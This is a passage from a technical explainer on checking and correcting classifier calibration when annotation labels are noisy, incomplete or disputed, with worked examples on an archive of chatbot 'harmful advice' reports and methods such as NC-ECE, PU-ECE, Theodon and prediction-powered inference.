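On ChaosNLI, even fitting T to majority labels reduced the error greatly, because the models were initially extremely overconfident, but the remaining error was about three times as large as when T was fitted to the annotators' answers. The gain from using the annotators' answers would probably be smaller in an ordinary text collection, since ChaosNLI consists of pairs chosen for disagreement. On small photographs with about 51 human labels each, fitting T to the annotators' answers instead of the majority label reduced the error from 4.29% to 1.51% for one model and from 4.48% to 0.85% for another.

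The last row of the table is for engineers who have only majority labels. The method mixes each label with an equal probability for every class, in a proportion set by the classifier's average uncertainty. It works if that uncertainty happens to match how much people disagree. For one classifier of skin images, with simulated annotators, it reduced the error only from 17.0% to 15.5%. When Tao and colleagues used the annotators' answers instead, the error was 7.1%.

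### Why one annotation per text can be enough

One answer per text did as well as a hundred because recalibration only requires the rate at which people say yes to texts with a given score, even though a single answer reveals little about its own text. Suppose 70% of readers would call each of 1,000 comments toxic. One random answer per comment gives about 700 positives, so a score of about 0.7 minimizes log loss. A hundred answers per comment lead to the same minimum, but a majority vote labels all 1,000 comments positive and moves the minimum to 1.

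With a fixed budget, it is even better to spread the answers over more texts. Someone who can pay for 3,000 answers learns more about the scores from 3,000 texts with one answer each than from 1,000 texts with three, because answers about the same text partly repeat one another. In all eight of Tao and colleagues' comparisons, which included images, using one answer per text gave results within 0.6 percentage points of using the full distribution.

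The annotator must be chosen at random from the people whose views the score is supposed to predict. If the same person labels every text, recalibration fits the scores to that person's labels. An organisation that has stored only the majority labels cannot recover the individual answers from them.

Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this in *Crowd-Calibrator*. They trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech on about 42,000 posts with up to five annotations each. Training on the spread of annotators' answers instead of the majority answer made the model only slightly less confident about disputed posts. They conclude that a model needs many more annotations per text to learn what a crowd believes.

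But training a classifier is harder than recalibrating one. Temperature scaling estimates one number from all the texts, whereas a classifier has to predict from the wording which posts people will dispute, and it can memorise the few answers it has. More posts might help as much as more annotations per post, but this experiment did not compare the two. Khurana and colleagues instead train a second model to estimate how a crowd would answer, and let the classifier abstain when its scores are far from that estimate. This worked better than existing methods on sentence pairs, which had 100 annotations each, but only about as well as those methods on hate speech.

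### Disagreement as information, as error, or as both

The discussion so far has treated the annotators' answers as what a classifier should predict, a view Plank (2022) defends in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She accepts that a single correct answer makes sense for a question such as "Does this image contain a bird?", but not for "Is this comment toxic?". Where several answers are plausible, she prefers the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right. She cites work on sentence pairs that found such variation in at least 20% of the data. Taking a majority vote removes this variation. Discarding disputed texts also removes it, and leaves the classifier with no examples of the texts on which its scores are most doubtful.

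The more traditional view is that annotators are all trying to report the same truth and sometimes fail, so engineers who hold it use several annotators to recover one true label. Annotators do get tired, misread texts and click at random. If one answer in ten is a random click, a comment that every reader finds toxic gets only 95% "yes" answers, and one that nobody finds toxic gets 5%. The share of "yes" answers then differs from the share of readers who find the comment toxic. Plank agrees that some disagreement is error, and says that researchers have largely neglected the problem of telling error from genuine disagreement.

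Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Their statistical framework describes how strongly annotator i tends to give text j its correct label on occasion t:

tendency = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

Here μⱼ stands for the true label, βⱼ for the difficulty of the text, ρᵢ for annotator i's lasting habits and σᵢⱼₜ for passing influences such as fatigue. An S-shaped function turns the tendency into a probability. If people can hold different but equally defensible views, μⱼ becomes μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is annotator i's interpretation of the text.

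Ordinary labels cannot separate an interpretation from a mistake, so Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. Four annotators labelled each pair and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. This allows two definitions of an error, and the results depend heavily on which one is used:

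| Definition of an error | Variation between texts | Variation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| The annotator later rejects her own label | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The figures are standard deviations on the log-odds scale. Disagreement with the consensus depended mainly on the text, but whether annotators stood by their own labels depended almost entirely on the annotator. Annotators were also somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous pairs, which suggests that many disagreements with the consensus were deliberate judgments rather than mistakes.

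Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but their last analysis gives this weaker support. It examines what determined whether one annotator accepted another's label. By their own criterion, individual truths should produce large variances between the people who wrote the labels and between particular pairs of people. These variances were only 0.02 and 0.23, compared with 0.94 between texts. The largest variance, 1.16, was between the people judging the labels, some of whom may just have been stricter than others. There were only four annotators, and the data look more like a mixture of shared difficulty, personal standards and mistakes. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

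### Choosing a reading for the task

If a fact exists independently of the annotators, such as whether a report mentions a particular medicine, disagreement is mostly error. The score should then estimate the probability that the fact holds, and the corrections for missing and wrong labels apply. But if the text doesn't reveal the fact, as when a report gives no indication of the writer's age, adding annotators won't help, and the labels have to come from another source.

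If a classifier is meant to predict how people will react to a text, as with toxicity or offence, the annotators' answers are what it should predict. The organisation should decide whose reactions matter, recruit annotators from that group, keep their individual answers and recalibrate the scores on them. A score that predicts the majority's answer is appropriate when a majority makes the decision, for instance when three moderators vote on whether to remove a comment. The calibration labels should then come from panels of the same size.

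"Harmful advice" probably falls between these cases. Annotators can check whether a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but they may reasonably disagree about whether telling someone to leave a job was harmful. The organisation could adapt the VariErr procedure by having several people label a sample of ambiguous reports and give their reasons, then showing them all the labels and reasons some weeks later. It could correct the labels that people withdraw and record any remaining disagreement as the share of people who chose each label. A score of 0.30 is the chance that a report describes harmful advice if most of the reports have a clear answer, or the share of people who would say that it does if they still disagree about individual reports.

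## Testing calibration when the test labels are also flawed

Once an organisation has decided what its scores should mean, it can test whether they are right. The usual test compares them with held-out labels, which normally contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. Suppose again that the archive's labellers mark 80% of the true positives and, by mistake, 5% of the true negatives. An engineer tests two classifiers. The first has learned the recorded frequencies exactly, and the second gives the true probabilities:

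| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Score for reports mostly about something else | 0.065 | 0.02 |
| Score for ambiguous reports | 0.275 | 0.30 |
| Score for fairly plain reports | 0.725 | 0.90 |
| ECE against the recorded labels | 0 | 0.052 |
| ECE against the true labels | 0.052 | 0 |

The test gives the wrong classifier the better score. A larger test set does not help, because more texts only reduce the chance variation around the ECE values of 0 and 0.052. A majority vote helps somewhat. If three labellers with these error rates judged every report independently, the majority would label 90% of the true positives and 0.7% of the true negatives as positive. The true probabilities would then have an ECE of 0.020, still above zero.

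### Testing on a clean sample

The best test uses a new sample with carefully checked labels:

1. Divide the range of scores into bands before looking at any labels. If people act on scores above a threshold, put a boundary there.
2. Draw texts at random within each band, leaving out any that engineers used for training or recalibration. Note how many texts the band contains in the whole collection.
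3. Shuffle the texts and have two people label them blind, as in the audit of the training labels. (If the score should predict the share of readers who would say yes, keep the individual answers of randomly chosen readers instead.)
4. Plot the share of positives in each band against the band's average score, with a 95% interval.
5. Weight each band by its share of the collection when calculating an overall figure, such as the ECE.

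Sampling by band matters most for rare categories. At Meta, posts that break the rules often make up less than 0.1% of the total, so a simple random sample of 5,000 posts would contain about five of them at most. Meta therefore samples posts with high classifier scores more heavily and stores the sampling weights, as its researchers Nguyen, Shi and colleagues describe in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (2022). The lowest band still needs its own sample, since it may hold positives that the original labellers overlooked.

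In the archive, an auditor might test the first classifier with 200 reports from each band:

| Score | Reports in band | Positives among 200 | Share positive | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 6,000 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| 0.275 | 3,000 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| 0.725 | 1,000 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

The lowest score is clearly too high and the highest too low, while the middle one could be right. Weighting the bands by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives the correct prevalence, 19.2%, and the correct ECE, 0.052. Without the weights, the auditor would get 41% and 0.082.

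### How many labels the test needs

If 70 of 100 texts in a band are positive, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.78. An average score of 0.80 in that band is probably too high, but the sample cannot distinguish between 0.65 and 0.75. To estimate a share r to within ±d, the auditor needs about 3.84 × r(1 − r) / d² labels:

| Share positive | Within ±0.10 | Within ±0.05 | Within ±0.02 |
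|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 96 | 384 | 2,401 |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 35 | 138 | 864 |

These numbers are for one band. Ten bands with a margin of ±0.05 could require over 3,000 labels, so it may be better to use four or five bands and put most of the labels around the scores where people make decisions. Bands with very low scores need a narrower margin, because ±0.02 is as large as a share of 0.02. A margin of ±0.01 for that share takes about 750 labels.

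Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can fail some of these comparisons by chance. With ten bands, there is a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval misses the correct value. Chance also inflates the ECE. To see how much of a measured ECE could be due to chance, the auditor can simulate labels from the scores. She gives each sampled text a positive label with a probability equal to its score, calculates the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. If the measured ECE is well within the range of the simulated ones, the sample contains no good evidence of miscalibration.

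Careful reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss 5% of the positives and wrongly mark 1% of the negatives as positive, the expected shares of texts marked positive in the three bands become 0.029, 0.29 and 0.86. The first is about 45% higher than the correct value of 0.02, so reviewers should recheck texts marked positive that have very low scores, along with a sample of the negatives.

### Correcting the test labels

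If nobody can supply clean labels, an analyst can still test a classifier with the faulty ones, provided she knows their error rates. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami propose a noise-corrected ECE (NC-ECE) for yes-or-no categories. Let A be 1 if the recorded label is positive and 0 if it is negative. The method replaces A with a corrected label:

U = (A − a) / (b − a).

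The proof takes two lines:

- Among true positives, A averages b, so U averages (b − a) / (b − a) = 1.
- Among true negatives, A averages a, so U averages (a − a) / (b − a) = 0.

The average of U in any score band therefore equals the share of items in that band that are truly positive, apart from chance variation. NC-ECE compares this average with the band's average score and otherwise works like ordinary ECE.

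In the archive, a recorded positive counts as 1.267 and a recorded negative as −0.067, as in the corrected loss. NC-ECE is 0.052 for the classifier that learned the recorded frequencies and 0 for the one that gives the true probabilities, so the better-calibrated classifier gets the lower error.

Corrected labels vary more than clean ones, so the test needs more of them. The analyst needs about four times as many to estimate the share of positives with the same precision among the fairly plain reports, and more than five times as many among the reports mostly about something else. The extra variation also inflates the ECE of good classifiers. In one of Hanada and Futami's simulations, a classifier with a true calibration error of about 1.0 percentage points had an average NC-ECE of 2.2.

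### Finding the noise rates without clean labels

An analyst cannot work out an annotator's error rates from that annotator's labels alone. Hanada and Futami give an example in which the same recorded labels fit either a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, which gives a calibration error of 12.5 points, or a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, which gives 15.6 points. Two annotators' answers alone are not enough either. Suppose half of the texts are positive, and the annotators both say yes to 31% of the texts, both say no to 31%, and disagree about the other 38%, with each annotator saying yes to half of those. One annotator could be right 80% of the time and the other 70%, or one could be right 90% of the time and the other 65%.

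The scores supply the missing information. The analyst splits the texts into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group and counts the answers in each. In the archive, the low-scoring group could be the 6,000 reports mostly about something else, and the high-scoring group the other 4,000. If a second annotator marks 90% of the true positives and 10% of the true negatives, the expected answers are:

| Share of reports | Low scores | High scores |
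|---|---|---|
| First annotator says yes | 0.065 | 0.3875 |
| Second annotator says yes | 0.116 | 0.46 |
| Both say yes | 0.0193 | 0.32675 |

These six numbers are enough to find six unknowns, namely the two noise rates of each annotator and the share of true positives in each group.

1. Between the groups, the first annotator's share of yes answers rises by 0.3225 and the second's by 0.344. The same rise in true positives causes both increases, so b − a must be 0.344 / 0.3225 = 1.067 times as large for the second annotator.
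2. If the annotators' answers in the low-scoring group were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.065 × 0.116 = 0.00754 of the reports. They actually do so for 0.0193. The excess of 0.01176 arises because both respond to the true label. In the high-scoring group, the excess is 0.1485.
3. If the first annotator says yes to a share r of a group, the excess divided by 1.067 equals (r − a)(b − r). The two groups therefore give two equations, (0.065 − a)(b − 0.065) = 0.0110 and (0.3875 − a)(b − 0.3875) = 0.1392. The solution is a = 0.05 and b = 0.80.

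These also determine the second annotator's rates and the shares of items that are truly positive in the two groups, 0.02 and 0.45. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the two groups must contain different shares of positives. If the shares are close, small chance differences in the annotators' answers can change the result a lot. The analyst also has to assume that the annotators say yes more often to positives than to negatives, because without this assumption the data would fit equally well with the two classes swapped.

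With three or more annotators, the pattern of agreement among them is enough to estimate each annotator's error rates and the prevalence, without using the classifier's scores. The usual tool for this is the Dawid–Skene model (1979).

### How well NC-ECE works

Hanada and Futami first tested the method on simulated data with three annotators. With 8,000 examples, its estimates were within half a point on average when the true calibration errors were 9.0 and 8.3 points. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, it was off by 1.3 points on average.

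They then trained six types of classifier on income, credit, mortgage and health-care records, and simulated two to four annotators who made mistakes at fixed rates. They recalibrated the scores with the simulated labels and checked them against the original ones. These are the average calibration errors in percentage points:

| Recalibration method | Using the annotators' average answers | Using corrected labels |
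|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 14.8 | 6.3 |
| Platt scaling | 12.0 | 2.5 |
| Average label in each of ten bins | 10.1 | 1.4 |

All three standard methods made the scores worse, since the error before recalibration was only 8.0 points. The correction usually helped, although corrected temperature scaling raised the error on the health-care records from 10.7 to 12.1 points. The simulated annotators made their mistakes independently and at constant rates, as the correction method assumes, so it was tested under favourable conditions.

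Hanada and Futami ran a harder test with labels from real annotators. They used a collection of small photographs, each labelled by three people, and a general-purpose image model that scored whether each photograph showed an animal or a vehicle. They treated the collection's original labels as the truth.

| Scores | Error against the original labels | Error against the annotators' average answers | NC-ECE |
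|---|---|---|---|
| Not recalibrated | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Recalibrated on the average answers | 4.4 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Recalibrated on corrected labels | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

Recalibrating on the average answers doubled the real error, although a test against those same answers showed a large improvement. NC-ECE ranked the three sets of scores correctly, even though nobody had checked whether the annotators' mistakes were independent. But this is weak evidence for categories such as harmful advice, because none of the experiments used text and hardly any picture is a borderline case between an animal and a vehicle.

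### Testing with known positives and unlabelled texts

Some organisations have a list of known positives but no reliable negatives. Kiryo, Futami and Sugiyama (2026), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a version of ECE for this situation, PU-ECE. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, derive it as a special case of a more general method. For each score band, it compares two quantities:

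- the prevalence multiplied by the share of known positives in the band, which estimates how much of the collection is positive and in this band;
- the share of all texts in the band multiplied by their average score, which is how much the scores predict.

PU-ECE is the sum of the absolute differences over all bands.

Suppose the archive's labellers marked a random 40% of the positives and no negatives. Of the 768 marked reports, 360 (46.9%) are ambiguous. Because the marked reports are a random sample of the positives, and the prevalence is 0.192, ambiguous positives should make up about 0.192 × 0.469 = 0.09 of the archive. A classifier trained on the marks gives a score of 0.12 to each of the 3,000 ambiguous reports, which are 30% of the archive, so it predicts a share of only 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036. Over the three kinds of report, its PU-ECE is 0.115, even though its ordinary ECE against the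 marks is zero. The true probabilities have a PU-ECE of zero.

In experiments on synthetic and benchmark data, Kiryo and colleagues found that PU-ECE performed about as well as ordinary ECE with complete labels. They also proved that, with the best bin width, PU-ECE's error shrinks at the same rate as ordinary ECE's as the sample grows.

The method needs the prevalence, which the earlier audit of 500 reports put between 16.0% and 22.9%. The true probabilities would have a PU-ECE of 0.032 using the lower figure and 0.037 using the higher one, so an analyst should repeat the calculation for both ends of the interval.

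The known positives must also be a random sample of all positives. After the keyword search for "dangerous", 720 of the 822 marked reports are ambiguous and only 90 are fairly plain. The true probabilities would then have a PU-ECE of 0.156. Scores of 0.56 for the ambiguous reports, 0.21 for the plain ones and 0.005 for the rest would have a PU-ECE of almost zero, even though they wrongly rank the ambiguous reports above the plain ones.

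### Calibration within subgroups

Errors in different parts of a collection can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 texts score 0.30, half of them short and half long. If 40% of the short texts and 20% of the long ones are positive, the scores look calibrated overall but are 10 percentage points too low for the short texts and 10 too high for the long ones.

Multicalibration requires the scores to match the frequency of positives within every subgroup on a chosen list, at every level of the score. Futami and Ishida show how to test this with incomplete labels. With known positives and unlabelled texts, the calculation is the same as for PU-ECE, except that the analyst counts only texts in both the subgroup and the score band. The result is the largest discrepancy in any combination of subgroup and score band.

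The discrepancy is weighted by the subgroup's size. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the collection and its scores are 30 points too high, it contributes only 0.003. Dividing by the subgroup's share of the collection gives the error within the subgroup, but the interval is worth checking because it will often be wide. Testing many subgroups is less of a problem, since the number of texts needed for a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations.

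The same approach works without any labelled texts if the analyst has two collections with known, different prevalences. Suppose 40% of the texts in collection A are positive and 10% of those in collection B. A certain score band contains 25% of A and 10% of B. If x is the share of all positives that fall in the band and y the share of all negatives, then

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.25 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.10.

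The solution is x = 0.55 and y = 0.05. The texts in this band should therefore have an average score of 0.4 × 0.55 / 0.25 = 0.88 in collection A and 0.55 in collection B. The calculation assumes that positives look alike in both collections and that negatives do too, which is doubtful if the collections come from different sources.

Futami and Ishida report that calibration estimates from such incomplete labels can track those from clean labels. They also found that classifiers trained on incomplete labels were often less well calibrated, and that incomplete labels could improve calibration even for classifiers trained on clean labels.

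### Recalibrating on flawed labels

A test that corrects for label errors can also guide recalibration. Penso does this for problems with several classes using noisy-adaECE, a version of ECE with bins that hold equal numbers of texts and a correction for label errors in each bin's accuracy. With four classes and 20% of labels flipped evenly to the other three, a classifier that classifies 90% of the texts in a bin correctly agrees with only 72.7% of their recorded labels. The method uses the known error rate to recover the 90% from the 72.7% and compares it with the average top score in the bin. It then chooses the temperature that gives the smallest corrected error.

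Penso reports that this method made recalibration more robust on ordinary and medical images, and also found that wrong labels harm recalibration more than they harm training. The method depends on a good estimate of the noise rates, and an error in that estimate carries over to the temperature.

*LWCal*, the method that gives less weight to labels that contradict the score, uses isotonic regression and needs no estimate of the noise rates. Its developers tested it with random forests on nine small tabular datasets, three of them artificial, after adding errors to the training and calibration labels. These are the average calibration errors against clean test labels, in percentage points:

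| Noise level | No recalibration | Isotonic regression | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 19.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 21.2 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| 40% | 18.5 | 16.6 | 19.8 |

At the highest noise level, LWCal made the scores worse. It was also no better than ordinary isotonic regression (an error of 14.6 points compared with 14.4) when positives were mislabelled more often than negatives, as usually happens when labellers overlook positives. A second version gradually moves the scores back towards their original values as more of the classifier's decisions differ from the labels. It reduced the error for this kind of mislabelling to 13.2 points.

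LWCal's assumption that a contradicting label is probably wrong fails for ambiguous texts. If 30% of a group is truly positive and the method gives the positive labels half the weight of the negative ones, it lowers a correct score of 0.30 to 0.18 (0.15 / 0.85).

An organisation with a small clean sample can combine it with its old labels. *Improving Model Probability Calibration by Integration of Large Data Sources* (Sergazinov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CalEM, a method for rare events where clean labels are expensive but a much larger source has biased ones. CalEM uses an approximate form of expectation-maximization, alternating between estimating the unknown true labels and refitting a correction similar to Platt scaling. The paper reports significant improvements in simulations and on marketing data. Of the three methods, this one seems the most promising for an archive that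 has already been audited, though the clean sample has to represent the texts the classifier will score.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

Estimating noise rates from several annotators requires their mistakes to be independent given the true label, meaning that one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. In practice, annotators may make the same mistakes because they had the same training, misread the same instruction or were misled by the same wording.

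In the extreme case where the second annotator copies every answer from the first, the two never disagree, so the equations give a = 0 and b = 1 for both, as if neither made any mistakes. NC-ECE then reduces to ordinary ECE on the faulty labels.

Partial copying causes a smaller error in the same direction. Suppose both annotators have rates of 0.05 and 0.80, and the second copies the first on 20% of the reports. The estimates become a = 0.038 and b = 0.842. The corrected share of positives among the fairly plain reports is then 0.85 instead of 0.90, and the true probabilities have an NC-ECE of 0.014.

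Language models are risky annotators for this purpose, since different models often mislabel the same texts, as Stolwijk and colleagues found.

With two annotators and two score groups, the analyst cannot detect shared mistakes, because there are six observed numbers and six unknowns to estimate from them. The same is true with three annotators and no score groups, where there are seven of each. Four annotators produce 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves enough data to check how well the model fits. A poor fit is evidence against the model's assumptions, but a good fit is less informative because some kinds of shared mistakes could also produce it.

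### When error rates change with the score

NC-ECE also assumes that labellers make mistakes at the same rate whatever the score, which may not be true. True positives with high scores are usually obvious, so labellers recognise them, but true negatives with high scores resemble positives, so labellers are more likely to mark them as positive by mistake.

Suppose the archive's labellers behave like this:

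| Kind of report | True positives marked | True negatives marked | Share recorded positive | Average corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly about something else | 50% | 2% | 0.030 | −0.01 |
| Ambiguous | 70% | 8% | 0.266 | 0.30 |
| Fairly plain | 95% | 20% | 0.875 | 1.09 |

Over the whole archive, a is 0.038 and b is 0.805. Even if the analyst knows both figures exactly, the true probabilities have an NC-ECE of 0.038. Their ordinary ECE against the faulty labels is only 0.018, so the correction makes the test less accurate. Averages below 0 or above 1 are a warning sign if the bands are large enough to rule out chance.

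Theodon, which Nguyen and colleagues developed and deployed at Meta, allows error rates to vary by labeller and score. For each labeller, it estimates two curves, one for the chance of correctly labelling a positive item at each score and one for the chance of correctly labelling a negative item. A third curve gives the share of items at each score that are truly positive, which serves as the recalibrated score. The curves are Gaussian processes, which can take almost any smooth shape. Theodon initially sets labellers' accuracy at about 80% and updates this estimate using their labels.

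There is some direct evidence that the rates vary with the score. Nguyen and colleagues examined the person who had labelled the most sentences from a collection of film reviews through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. As the score rose, this person recognised a larger share of the true positives and a smaller share of the true negatives, judged against the reference labels. But some score ranges contained almost none of this person's labels, and results from one labeller can't show how common the pattern is.

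Theodon, which lets each labeller's error rates vary, gave better calibration than constant error rates on one of two public collections. With three labels per sentence, the classifier's ECE on film reviews was 23.0% before recalibration, 8.1% with constant error rates for each labeller and 6.6% with Theodon. On music recordings sorted by genre, constant rates did about as well as Theodon (4.0% and 4.1%). There were only 700 recordings, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that simpler models may be better for small collections. They used 100 score bins, which leaves about ten film-review sentences per bin in the test set, so chance probably explains part of the remaining error.

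Theodon still assumes that labellers make independent mistakes once the true label and the score are known. It also relies more heavily on its starting expectation in score ranges with few labels. An auditor can check both kinds of model with a small clean sample, by comparing the recorded labels with the clean ones in each score band and seeing whether a and b stay roughly constant. In the example above, 100 true positives from the ambiguous reports and 100 from the plain ones would very probably reveal the difference between 70% and 95%.

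### Choosing a check

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on held-out labels from the same source | Whether the scores match the recorded frequencies | Whether the labels are right |
| Clean sample within score bands | Whether the scores match the true frequencies, and how uncertain the answer is | Mistakes that the reviewers share, or errors that cancel out within a band |
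| NC-ECE | Whether the scores match the true frequencies, if annotators make independent mistakes at constant rates | Shared mistakes, or error rates that change with the score |
| PU-ECE | Whether the scores match the true frequencies, if the known positives are a random sample | The prevalence, or how somebody selected the positives |
| Noisy-adaECE | Whether the top scores match the true accuracy, if the noise rates are right | Whether the noise rates are right |
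| Calibration within subgroups | Errors that cancel out in the collection as a whole | Errors in groups that nobody put on the list |
| Theodon's curves | How each labeller's error rates change with the score | Mistakes that the labellers share |

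## Setting thresholds, counting texts and comparing groups with the scores

Some uses of the scores require more accuracy than others. Ranking requires the least, because only the order matters. If the organisation has time to read 1,000 reports, it can take the 1,000 with the highest scores without choosing a threshold. Missing labels don't change which reports those are, as long as the labellers overlooked every kind of positive equally often. But the organisation can't learn from a ranking how many of the 1,000 will be positive, or whether the next 1,000 are worth reading. Deciding about single texts and estimating how common a category is both require probabilities.

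### Deriving a threshold from the costs

Suppose that reading any report means a loss of 1 unit for the organisation, and leaving a harmful-advice report unread means a loss of 5. If the true probability that a report is a harmful-advice report is p, leaving it unread has an expected loss of 5p. The organisation should therefore read it if 5p is at least 1, which means p is at least 0.2.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general rule in the same way. Let F₀ and F₁ be the costs of flagging a negative and a positive text, and L₀ and L₁ the costs of leaving them alone. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p is at least

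t = (F₀ − L₀) / (F₀ − L₀ + L₁ − F₁),

which is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0 + 5 − 1) = 0.2 here. The familiar 0.5 is right only if the two kinds of error are equally costly. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank may sensibly refuse even though it is probably legitimate. He also recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities, instead of changing the mix of positives and negatives until 0.5 happens to work.

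The threshold t applies to the true probability, but the classifier's scores estimate the recorded probability. With missing labels, q(x) = c × p(x), so p(x) is at least t exactly when q(x) is at least ct. With errors in both directions, the threshold becomes a + (b − a)t, provided that b is larger than a. For the archive with 40% of positives marked, and for the one with a = 0.05 and b = 0.80, this gives:

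| Threshold for the true probability | Threshold for the score, missing labels | Threshold for the score, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0875 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

Skipping this step can raise the total cost. When labels are missing, the three kinds of report score 0.008, 0.12 and 0.36. If the organisation applies the 0.2 threshold unchanged, it reads only the 1,000 fairly plain reports and misses 1,020 positives, at a total cost of 1,000 + 5 × 1,020 = 6,100. With the translated threshold of 0.08, it also reads the ambiguous reports, and the cost falls to 4,000 + 5 × 120 = 4,600. Choosing the threshold with the lowest cost on held-out recorded labels would not help, because every overlooked positive would count as a report that was safe to skip.

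Uncertainty about c can matter less for a decision than for a probability. The audit put c between 0.34 and 0.48, so the translated threshold lies between about 0.07 and 0.10, and the organisation would read the same reports with any threshold in that range.

No single threshold works if the labellers found some kinds of positive more easily than others, because the correct threshold, e(x) × t, then varies with the text. After the keyword search for "dangerous", the ambiguous reports, which contained the keyword, scored 0.24, and the plain ones, which did not, scored 0.09. With t = 0.5, the correct thresholds are 0.40 for the ambiguous reports and 0.05 for the plain ones, so only the plain reports should pass. Any single threshold low enough to pass them would also pass the ambiguous reports.

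### Four ways to estimate how common a category is

The simplest method is to classify and count. With N texts in the collection,

estimated prevalence = (number of texts with a score of at least t) / N.

This is correct only if the false positives and the missed positives are equally numerous. Dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data*, illustrate this with a classifier that gets only 77% of texts right. Given 1,000 positives and 500 negatives, it finds 830 of the positives and wrongly flags 170 of the negatives, so it reports exactly 1,000. Given 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, the same classifier with the same error rates would flag 415 + 340 = 755 texts as positive.

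A threshold that works well for decisions therefore often gives an inaccurate count. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, the archive appears to contain 10% positives at a threshold of 0.5 and 40% at 0.2, while the true prevalence is 19.2%.

The second method averages the scores:

estimated prevalence = (1 / N) × Σ sᵢ.

Averaging the scores needs no threshold, but any fault in the labels carries over to the estimate. In the archive with missing labels, the average is 0.6 × 0.008 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.077. The organisation would estimate that 7.7% of the reports describe harmful advice, when 19.2% do.

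The third method, the adjusted count, comes from Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*. It treats the classifier like a labeller with known error rates. If the classifier flags a share TPR of the positives and a share FPR of the negatives, then

estimated prevalence = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. In the archive, a threshold that flags the 1,000 plain reports catches 900 of the 1,920 positives and 100 of the 8,080 negatives. TPR is then 0.469 and FPR 0.0124, and the formula turns the 10% flagged into 19.2%.

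Those rates come from the true labels. Measured against the recorded labels in the missing-label archive, TPR is 360 / 768 = 0.469 and FPR is 640 / 9,232 = 0.069, because most of the correctly flagged reports count as false positives. With these rates, the adjustment corrects the classifier's errors but not the labellers' errors, so the adjusted count is 7.7%, the same as the average score.

The fourth method, prediction-powered inference, averages the scores over the whole collection and adds the average error found in a random sample of n labelled texts:

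estimated prevalence = (1 / N) × Σ sᵢ + (1 / n) × Σ (yⱼ − sⱼ).

If an auditor checks 500 random reports with an average score of about 7.7% and finds that 96 (19.2%) are positive, the scores are 11.5 points too low on average. Adding those points to the average score gives a corrected estimate of 19.2%. As Zhang and Martinez (2025) explain in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, this method is valid because the labelled texts were sampled at random, and it needs no assumption about how the classifier errs.

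Poor scores make this estimate less precise but don't bias it. From the 500 labels alone, the margin of error is about ±3.5 percentage points. Adding the faulty scores reduces it to ±2.9, and correct probabilities would reduce it to ±2.5. These are the results for the archive with missing labels:

| Method | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Count scores of 0.5 or more | 0% |
| Average the scores | 7.7% |
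| Adjusted count, with error rates from the recorded labels | 7.7% |
| Adjusted count, with error rates from correct labels | 19.2% |
| Average score divided by the correct c | 19.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference with 500 checked reports | 19.2% ± 2.9 points |

### The dispute over averaging calibrated probabilities

Researchers disagree about whether averaging the scores works, even when the labels are sound and the scores are calibrated. Forman argues that it "cannot work" because calibrated probabilities depend on how common positives were in the training data, so they stop being calibrated once that share changes. This is a serious objection because people usually want to count texts when the share may have changed.

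Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, argue that the choice between the adjusted count and calibrated probabilities depends on where the labels come from. Some labels exist before the text and shape it, as when an author's identity affects the style. If such a label becomes more common, the texts within each class should still look the same, as the adjusted count assumes. Other labels come from annotators who read a finished text and judge it. A new collection may contain different texts, but annotators should judge a given text as they did before, in which case calibrated probabilities remain correct.

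The archive shows what is at stake. Suppose the organisation calibrated its classifier correctly this year and applies it to next year's reports:

| What changed | True prevalence | Average score | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.2% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Positives became more common, but positives and negatives each look as before | 40.0% | 28.8% | 40.0% |
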